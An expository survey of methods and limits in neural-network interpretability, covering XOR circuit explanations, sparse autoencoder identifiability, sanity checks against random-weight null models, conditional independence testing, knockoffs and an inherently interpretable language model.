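A small example is enough to define the tests. The XOR function of two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Let [u] again be u when u is positive and zero otherwise. The network

u₁ = [A + B],  u₂ = [A + B − 0.5],

which outputs 1 if 3u₁ − 4u₂ exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise, computes XOR.

| Inputs | u₁ | u₂ | 3u₁ − 4u₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
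| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit is a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. To test a circuit, the analyst runs it without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's. If the analyst removes u₂ here, the remaining circuit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so its error is ¼.

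XOR is true when "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, which suggests reading u₁ as "A or B" (0 means false, 1 or 2 means true) and u₂ as "A and B" (only 1.5 means true). But u₁ can also be read as "A and B" (only 2 means true) and u₂ as "A or B" (any positive value means true). Both readings give the correct output for all four inputs.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. The analyst runs the network on one input, the source, and records u₁, then runs it on another input, the base, with u₁ replaced by the recorded value. The analyst also makes the corresponding replacement in the proposed algorithm. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the network has u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0 after the replacement, so it outputs 1. On the first reading, "A or B" becomes true while "A and B" stays false, so the algorithm also outputs 1. On the opposite reading, both statements are false,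 so the algorithm outputs 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. When the analyst replaces u₁, the first reading is right for all 16 pairs and the opposite reading is right for only 6. An algorithm is perfectly causally aligned with the network if the accuracy is 1 for each of the algorithm's internal variables.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

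Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such criteria leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each learned XOR.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit, kept those with zero error, and listed all the consistent ways to assign a logic gate to each unit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for units that were causally aligned with the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 159 ways, so neither the algorithm nor its location was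 unique.

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In 12 of them, one first-layer unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other 12, the two units swap roles. This is the same ambiguity as with u₁ and u₂.

Some of the counted explanations differ only in wording. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four were perfectly aligned with that second network. Two of these, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and can be mapped to the same units. But for each formula, either of two units could represent whether at least one input is 1, so some explanations differ in where they locate the computation in the network.

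As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the search covered only fairly sparse circuits and assigned each gate to a single unit. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one causal alignment.

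Changes to the training did not make the explanations unique. Networks that learned more gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but there was no clear change beyond four gates. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Unbalanced training data increased the number of circuits. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of aligned algorithms.

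XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. A richer task would test each explanation more strictly, but a larger network also contains more candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then searched its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can be combined with the complete earlier layers to form a perfect circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least as many. This shows that the problem can persist in a network with hundreds of units and realistic inputs, though it does not establish how many explanations a language model has.

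### When the alignment map does the computing

In real networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers search for a map from whole layers of activations to the algorithm's variables. If they place no restrictions on the map, causal alignment becomes almost meaningless.

Suppose a layer only copies the inputs A and B, and later layers compute their XOR. An interchange intervention can still make it look as if the copying layer already contains V = A XOR B. The map from (A, B) to (V, A) is reversible, because V and A together determine B. The intervention takes V from the source input, keeps A from the base input, converts the pair back into (A, B) and runs the rest of the network. The output always equals the source's V, so the accuracy is 1, even though the XOR in the copying layer is computed by the map.

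Sutter and co-authors showed in 2025 that this problem is general. Without restrictions on the map, almost any algorithm can be aligned with almost any network, even one with random weights. Allowing only linear maps rules out the example, because no weighted sum of A and B separates the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0. But the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network stores its variables linearly.

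### Underspecification and overdetermination

The flexible map is a case of underspecification, in which the evidence is too weak to narrow the allowed explanations to one. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by requiring linear maps or penalising complexity.

Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways that each suffice for the behaviour. Suppose a network contains two copies of the XOR network above and outputs 1 if either copy does. Deleting either copy leaves every answer unchanged, so there are two perfect circuits with no hidden unit in common. We cannot use simplicity to choose between them, because they are identical. Similarly, deleting one component of a language model can leave the behaviour intact because others compensate.

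*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing overdetermination with interventions that probe the network more thoroughly. With base (0, 1) and source (0, 0), replacing all the units of the first copy leaves the output at 1, although it would be 0 if the algorithm were located only in that copy. This shows that there is a second pathway, and the better explanation is that either copy is enough to produce the output. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, so an analyst may not know in advance which interventions will expose it.

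The paper describes both problems with one formula. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output after a particular replacement, and let e be an explanation. The expected error of e is

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, answer to q implied by e)],

where D measures the difference between the answers and the average is over a chosen distribution of questions. The explanation is identifiable if only one allowed e has the lowest expected error, apart from harmless relabelling. If some explanation answers every question exactly, asking fewer questions cannot make it more identifiable, because every explanation that was exact before will still be exact.

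### Sparse autoencoders

In a language model, a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of units hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations in terms of learned features. The underlying model is

x = Dz + error = z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M + error.

Here x is the list of activations in one layer. The columns d₁, …, d_M of the matrix D, called the dictionary, are directions, one per feature. The code z gives the strength of each feature in this input. There are more directions than activations, but at most k entries of z are nonzero. An encoder computes z from x, and the common TopK version keeps only the k largest values. Training adjusts the encoder and D to make the squared length of x − Dz small.

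Renumbering the features is harmless, and so is doubling d₁ while halving z₁. If z can be negative, reversing the signs of both d₁ and z₁ is harmless too. Researchers remove the ambiguity of scale by giving every direction length 1. At best, a solution is unique apart from such changes.

Whether an explanation is unique depends mostly on sparsity, the limit on how many features may be active at once. For example, with the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the two activations (1, 1) are the sum of the first two directions, or about 1.41 times the third. If only one feature may be active, only the second description is possible, but if two may be active, both are allowed.

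*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical condition for uniqueness when D is known. A code with at most k nonzero entries is unique if every set of 2k directions in D is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two such codes gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and D would map it to zero, which is impossible if those directions are independent. Checking the condition is computationally intractable in general, but randomly drawn directions satisfy it with probability one when 2k is no larger than the number of activations. A typical setting, with 768 activations and k = 40, is well within this limit. The main difficulties are instead that real autoencoders reproduce activations only approximately, so different codes can fit about equally well, and that they must also learn D from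 the data.

### How much recurs from one training run to the next

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. TopK autoencoders were more sensitive to the seed than those that use a penalty on the size of z.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compared both the directions and the codes across training runs. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 directions and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model from 2023, and paired the most similar directions from different runs. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions score near 0. For the same input, the features active in both runs made up on average 40% of those active in either, or about 23 shared features out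 of each run's 40. For an image model, the similarity was 0.84 and the overlap 52%.

Codes can be unstable even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries and any continuous encoder, another encoder is equally accurate but sometimes activates different features. In the example with three directions, one encoder could describe (1, 1) with the first two features and another with the third.

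They also prove a positive result, under three main conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small for almost every input.
- The directions active in any two observed inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. More precisely, D changes the squared length of any code that uses only those features by at most a fixed percentage.
- Features occur in varied combinations and strengths, so that no two are always active together.

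Two separately trained autoencoders that meet these conditions have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The near-perpendicularity condition can be estimated from data because it concerns only combinations that actually occur.

Nelson and colleagues then changed the autoencoder to bring it closer to these conditions. The table shows the results on the language model, with the activations scaled to length 1.

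| Version | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises directions far from perpendicular | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also has a multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On simulated data with independently drawn random directions, the last version reduced the error to 0.001 and reached an overlap of 0.997. On the language model, it had the lowest error of the four, 0.148, but was also the least stable. This does not contradict the theorem, because that error is far from zero. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is training, which may reach different solutions from different starting points.

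### When an autoencoder recovers true features

Agreement between runs does not establish that the features are real, since both runs could be wrong in the same way. Other theorems concern whether the data determine the true features, assuming that the activations are sparse combinations of them.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each input contains only a few features, that each feature is reasonably strong when it occurs, and that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that, among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

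Under these conditions, the data determine the features up to order, scale and splitting. Another valid dictionary may split a feature for dogs into several, such as one for dogs in English text and one for dogs in French text. A suitable weighted sum of these features still points in the direction of the original.

The limit on co-occurrence is the hardest condition to reconcile with language. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1%, but nearly every text about a dog is also about an animal. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

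They also prove that a training algorithm recovers every feature if the true directions are random and the features are about equally common. The theorem requires roughly n(1/p)^(1/h²) hidden units, where n is the number of features, p is the share of inputs that activate a unit, and h measures the features' strength. With p = 0.01 and three equally strong features per input, h² is ⅓, and the formula gives a million units per feature. In simulations, three units or fewer per feature could be enough, because units that had learned a feature made others less likely to learn it. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the practical version of the algorithm was more consistent across seeds than TopK, but less consistent than the version with a size penalty in three of four comparisons.

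Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for a simplified autoencoder that has no bias terms and whose encoder and decoder share weights. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the network stores them in two activations. The second and third features point in opposite directions, so the activations are 0.5 and 0.2. The optimal autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The last two are wrong, but the three together would produce the same activations, so no other decoder could rule them out from this input alone.

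Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where an input almost never contains more than one feature. Chen and colleagues can allow several features per input because they assume that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular, and such directions interfere much less than opposite ones. Researchers can't easily check whether real features meet either condition, because they observe only the activations, not the features themselves.

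### A testable theory of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a way to test the assumption that true features exist. They suppose that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most K "atomic" features with positive strengths, and that the features' directions are far enough from linearly dependent for the activations to determine the strengths. If the data cover enough combinations and strengths, every exact description must use at least K features for some input. A description with the same total number of features and the same limit K must be the atomic one, apart from the order of its features. A description with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them for some input.

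A language model might have far more atoms than an autoencoder has directions. Peng and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with m directions, a suitable sparsity setting and nearly optimal error still recovers the most common atoms. It recovers any atom whose frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. The theorem also assumes, among other conditions on the data, that no atom always occurs with another.

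The theory predicts that many features of a small autoencoder will reappear in all larger ones, that autoencoders trained on different texts will share the features common in both sets of texts, and that large enough autoencoders will contain both broad features and their subtypes. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions.

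About 70% of the directions in autoencoders of size 4,096 had a match in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26–59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. On average, broad and narrow categories of places, species and word beginnings were easiest to recover with the two largest autoencoder sizes.

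These results are evidence against the view that larger autoencoders simply replace broad features with narrower ones. But a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The high persistence is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain most of it, because it guarantees much less than the experiments found. If an atom's frequency falls as the inverse square of its rank, the guaranteed number of recovered atoms grows like √m. For m = 4,096 this is 64 times an unknown constant, whereas about 2,900 directions persisted.

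The treatment of subtypes also shows what remains ambiguous. Suppose a feature for animals, with strength z₁ and direction d₁, is active whenever a feature for dogs, with strength z₂ and direction d₂, is active. Then for any positive number c,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − cd₁).

The two descriptions are equally sparse, and each feature is active for the same texts in both, but the dog feature's direction differs. Peng and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a large enough autoencoder recovers when such features are active, but not their exact directions. A researcher could rely on this result to find texts about dogs, but not to decide which direction to remove from the activations.

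Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the internal layers of language models, where researchers most often use sparse autoencoders. The theory also assumes that an exact sparse description exists, which the approximate reconstructions obtained in practice cannot confirm.

### When several explanations can coexist

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with forces or with energies, and an engineer can describe a computer program by its purpose, its algorithm or its machine code. In the same way, "the network computes XOR" and "the network combines 'A or B' with 'not both'" are both correct descriptions of the small network, at different levels.

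This reply does not cover the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They fixed the behaviour and the type of explanation, so many of the explanations assign different roles to the same units or place the same step in different units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that researchers may choose different questions for different purposes. But once they fix the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanations fit best is an objective matter. If several fit equally well, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

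A more pragmatic version of the reply is that an explanation needs only to predict or control the network. This works when all the remaining explanations give the same answer to the user's question. In the network with two copies of XOR, either circuit is enough to predict the output, but deleting only one does not stop the network from computing XOR.

The available tests determine which explanations can be ruled out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, suppose that a change of sentiment always comes with a change of topic in the available texts. A learned feature may then represent the sentiment, the topic or a mixture. Which of these it represents makes no difference to predictions for similar texts, but it matters to a developer who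 wants to change the sentiment and keep the topic. Joshi and colleagues also point out that deleting a circuit shows how the deletion affects the tested prompts, but does not show that the behaviour arises only in that circuit. A developer who relies on the deletion for new prompts needs evidence that no other pathway produces the behaviour on those prompts.

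## What would justify a claim about what a model has learned

A developer who finds a circuit or a learned feature needs to know whether the same method would have found something equally convincing in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers check this with a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism, such as a network with random weights. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations of such networks.

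### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classification. For one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients with respect to a late layer instead of the pixels. Guided Backprop's maps did not change, which fits the earlier calculation where it reproduced a random network's input.

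With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline survives because, with a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are.

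In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images, but their Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients maps still traced the handwritten digits. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

The results of these tests depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects each, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random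 network. The two sets of results are compatible because Guided Backprop can reveal which of two objects a trained network uses and still produce a convincing outline for a random network.

### Features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a separate language model describe it from texts in which it was active. The same model then judged, using only this description, whether the words marked in other texts activated the feature.

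In many settings, the average scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. In a control condition, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector every time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to about chance.

The descriptions of a random network's features can be correct. A random network turns each word into a fixed list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "dog", and the description "the word dog" predicts its activity well and scores highly. The high score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. They claim only that the average score fails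 to show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained networks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed either the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. On a trained model with two billion parameters, they report interpretability scores of 0.87 for these restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for ordinary ones. On editing the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

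The restricted features could still learn a lot under the limit of 0.8. A feature can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

In a simulation with known features, Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into 100 activations. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

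### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many small regions separately, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty unrelated regions will look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, with all its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence's words, and reduced each layer to its principal components. Some components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative.

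A correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations. With 600 comparisons, for example, about 30 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 600, which limits the probability of even one false finding to 5%.

The correction does not solve a second problem. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a layer's activations, and it did better than chance on held-out sentences. This association can be real even in a random network, which preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, because words such as "awful" predict sentiment. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the network has learned to recognise sentiment.

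The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. The table applies them to the random BERT and to the small XOR networks from the discussion of circuits.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Chance correlations in the random BERT | More data, other random seeds, corrections for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification: even the best allowed explanation fits badly | A linear surrogate for a network that computes XOR | Reporting the remaining error and allowing other kinds of explanation |
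| Non-identifiability | Two copies of an XOR circuit, each sufficient alone | More varied interventions, or reporting every explanation that fits |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment | Stating the estimand and comparing with a null model |

Of the four problems, standard statistical corrections address only estimation error. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most serious, which is reasonable for circuits. For importance scores and attributions, the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed seems at least as serious, because two correct calculations on the same model can support opposite conclusions about whether a feature matters.

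### A test against null models

To find out whether a result depends on training, the paper proposes the following test.

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights B times.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including the training of the probe.
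4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is (1 + this count)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 100 null models match or beat the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number B of null models. If the trained network were just another draw from the null distribution, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. A small B only limits how low the p-value can go, to a minimum of 0.048 with 20 null models and about 0.01 with 100.

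The researchers applied the test to three probing results, using 100 null models each time. The first used the ordinary trained BERT and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.

The second concerned parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Every layer seemed informative when compared with always choosing the most common label, but only the middle layers remained significant when compared with random networks, and the effects were much smaller. The word itself carries much of the information about its part of speech, and random layers preserve that information.

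In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers maintained or slightly increased it. In the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the null models. This is good evidence that training the upper layers affects how the network represents location, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

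The null model therefore determines what a significant result means. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they would have attributed to the upper layers what the embeddings had learned.

The paper states that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain when the null models have fully random weights. This is too strong, because a valid test at the 5% level still allows false positives up to 5% of the time, and testing many layers brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. With twelve layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A p-value computed from 100 null models cannot be that low, and at least 239 are needed.

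A significant result also shows only that the trained network scores higher than the null models. In the network with two copies of the XOR circuit, either copy could easily score higher than a random network, but this would not show that the behaviour depends on that copy alone.

### Why "adds nothing" is hard to test

Analysts often want to test whether a feature X adds any information about the response Y once the other features Z are known. If it adds none, Y and X are conditionally independent given Z. A test of this hypothesis is valid at the 5% level if it rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution for which the hypothesis is true. Its power is the probability that it rejects when the hypothesis is false.

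Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if a conditional independence test is valid at the 5% level for all continuous distributions, its power is at most 5% against every alternative. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

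Shah and Peters prove this by hiding X in the later digits of Z. Suppose Z is 0.417263…, X is 0.83, and Y depends on both. Keeping the first six digits of Z and appending the digits of X gives 0.41726383. This new value differs from Z by less than a millionth, but it contains X, so also knowing X adds no information about Y. With a little noise added to keep the distribution continuous, this method produces data that look almost the same as the original but satisfy the hypothesis that X and Y are independent given Z. If a test rejects that hypothesis on the original data more often than its permitted false-positive rate, it also does so on the constructed data, where the hypothesis is true, so the test is not valid.

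Ordinary independence is easier to test because the analyst can shuffle X and recompute the result. The theorem also does not apply when Z has only a few categories, because the analyst can then test independence within each category.

Every useful test of whether a feature adds information depends on an assumption that excludes implausible cases, such as a patient's blood pressure being hidden in the sixth decimal place of their age, because nothing else can exclude them. Even with such an assumption, a non-significant result does not prove that the feature adds nothing, since the test may have lacked power.

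Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is about prediction accuracy, which analysts know how to assess. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z, multiplies the two prediction errors for each case, and averages the products. If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the average divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal, provided that the product of the two models' mean squared distances from the true regression functions shrinks faster than 1/n. This condition holds if each mean squared distance shrinks faster than 1/√n, the same rate as in the theory of LOCO intervals.

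The test detects only some kinds of dependence. If X is standard normal and independent of Z, and Y = X², the products average zero even though X completely determines Y.

### Knockoffs

Another solution is to assume knowledge of the features instead of the response. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) assume that the joint distribution of the features is known but allow the response to depend on them in any way. For each feature, they generate an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that serves as a control. They do this without using the response, and swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.

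The analyst then fits a model to the features and knockoffs together, computes an importance score for each, and subtracts each knockoff's score from its feature's. For a feature that adds nothing given the others, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The analyst can therefore use the number of large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones are false discoveries.

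If 50 genes have differences of at least t and 4 have differences of −t or below, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%. The analyst finds the smallest t for which this estimate is at most 10% and selects the genes with differences of at least t. The expected share of false discoveries is then at most 10%, whatever the sample size. The scores can come from a random forest, even though the forest's own "z-scores" have no theoretical justification as tests of significance.

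The method suits genetics, where researchers often know more about how genes vary together than about how they cause disease. In data on Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. They also report preliminary evidence that the method works when the feature distribution is estimated, though the exact guarantee requires the true distribution.

Strong correlation between features reduces the method's power. In the running example, where two Gaussian features have correlation 0.9, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original if the two features are treated alike, so the scores of original and knockoff will usually be close. If a relevant feature has an exact copy, both count as irrelevant, as they do under the total Sobol index.

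### Finding the network's own mechanism

Tests can rule out some false claims, but researchers disagree about what a successful explanation must achieve. Many in mechanistic interpretability want to find the algorithm the network uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this aim. It argues that a network can generalise only by using regularities in its training data, so its internal computations contain an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract.

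They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. For example, the two networks described earlier both compute the distance between x₁ and x₂. A description of one gives the right outputs for both, but the right activations only for the network it describes. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the network itself, refer to things present in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false.

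This standard clearly distinguishes a true explanation from a plausible story, but the evidence may not single out one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found many descriptions of a single small network that passed the usual tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation is unique, but researchers would still need evidence to tell it apart from competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that the whole project depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn.

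### Usefulness and causal claims

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or change the network's behaviour. This standard is easier to apply, because success is measurable and several explanations can be useful at once. But an intervention can be useful without revealing anything the network has learned. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with restricted features worked as well as ordinary ones for editing a language model. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to make the edit, but it undermines the edit as evidence that the model stores its knowledge in those features.

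An explanation that is useful in one setting also may not be useful in another. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on test prompts but that are unreliable on different data. They propose that researchers state which quantity they estimated, which changes to the network they considered, and which alternative explanations remain possible.

Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can claim that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model computes the refusal there. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim a causal effect, but only for the replacements and prompts they tested. The same limit applies to deleting a circuit. A high score for the description of an autoencoder's feature supports only the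 claim that the description predicts when the feature is active.

Both realists and pragmatists can accept this standard, since it limits claims to the evidence whatever the explanation is for. Its weakness is that people usually need claims about untested cases, as when a developer wants to know whether the model will refuse next month's harmful requests. Extending the result to those requests means assuming that the same mechanism will operate, and this assumption may be false even when it is stated. The experiments also take a lot of work, because each intervention may need many runs and human judgements of the outputs.

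### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Another defence of post-hoc methods is that they can suggest ideas for scientists to test by other means. A biologist can test the twenty highest-ranked genes in the laboratory and base any conclusion on the experiments rather than the scores. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which chess grandmasters improved their play by studying concepts extracted from a chess program. The paper on dead salmons also exempts exploratory work from its framework.

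The objection is that poor suggestions waste experiments, because if the ranking reflects noise, the twenty genes are no better than twenty chosen at random. Knockoffs can help by limiting the expected share of false leads. The biologist also needs to test the genes on new data, because a pattern chosen for standing out in one data set will stand out again in the same data.

### Building the explanation into the model

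Developers can avoid some of these problems by designing a model whose explanations are part of its computation. Rudin's case for simple models concerns noisy tabular data and does not extend to language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative for language. In August 2026 their company, Guide Labs, described Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that explains its outputs in terms of named concepts, input words and similar training texts.

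The developers first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sports to narrow topics such as ranked-choice ballot counting. They trained a program to label texts with these concepts and used it on over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Steerling-8B learned from these labels as well as from the text. Its main network resembles that of other language models, but a concept layer between this network and the output makes the score of every possible next token a sum:

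score of token y = contributions of the concepts to y + residual.

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 3.1, with 2.0 coming from the concept of football, 0.6 from competition and 0.5 from the residual. Removing the football contribution lowers the score to exactly 1.1. A developer can therefore calculate in advance how such an edit will change the scores, which is not generally possible for a feature that an autoencoder finds after training.

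Because these scores are logits, which can all shift together without changing any probability, the user has to compare a concept's contributions across tokens.

Steerling-8B's outputs are traced to the input by replacing one token at a time with a mask and measuring how much the score changes. The model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so masking doesn't force it to extrapolate, as ordinary shuffling can. But if a prompt contains the same fact twice, masking either mention alone may have little effect.

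Madsen and colleagues claim a guarantee for particular questions, not that the whole network is transparent. The sum is exact, but it does not explain how the layers below computed the strength of each concept. A concept's name may also be incomplete. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be correct, but a user would misunderstand the reason for it. The model retrieves training texts that it represents as similar to the output, but those texts need not have caused the output.

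The fixed library of concepts makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but they may still disagree, because two equally accurate models could weight the same concepts differently.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored on average within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2–16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate how much interpretability lowers scores, since a conventional model with less training would also score lower.

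Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Those measures need null models too. For example, developers could train the same architecture with the concept labels shuffled between texts, to see how much of the improvement depends on the labels' meaning.
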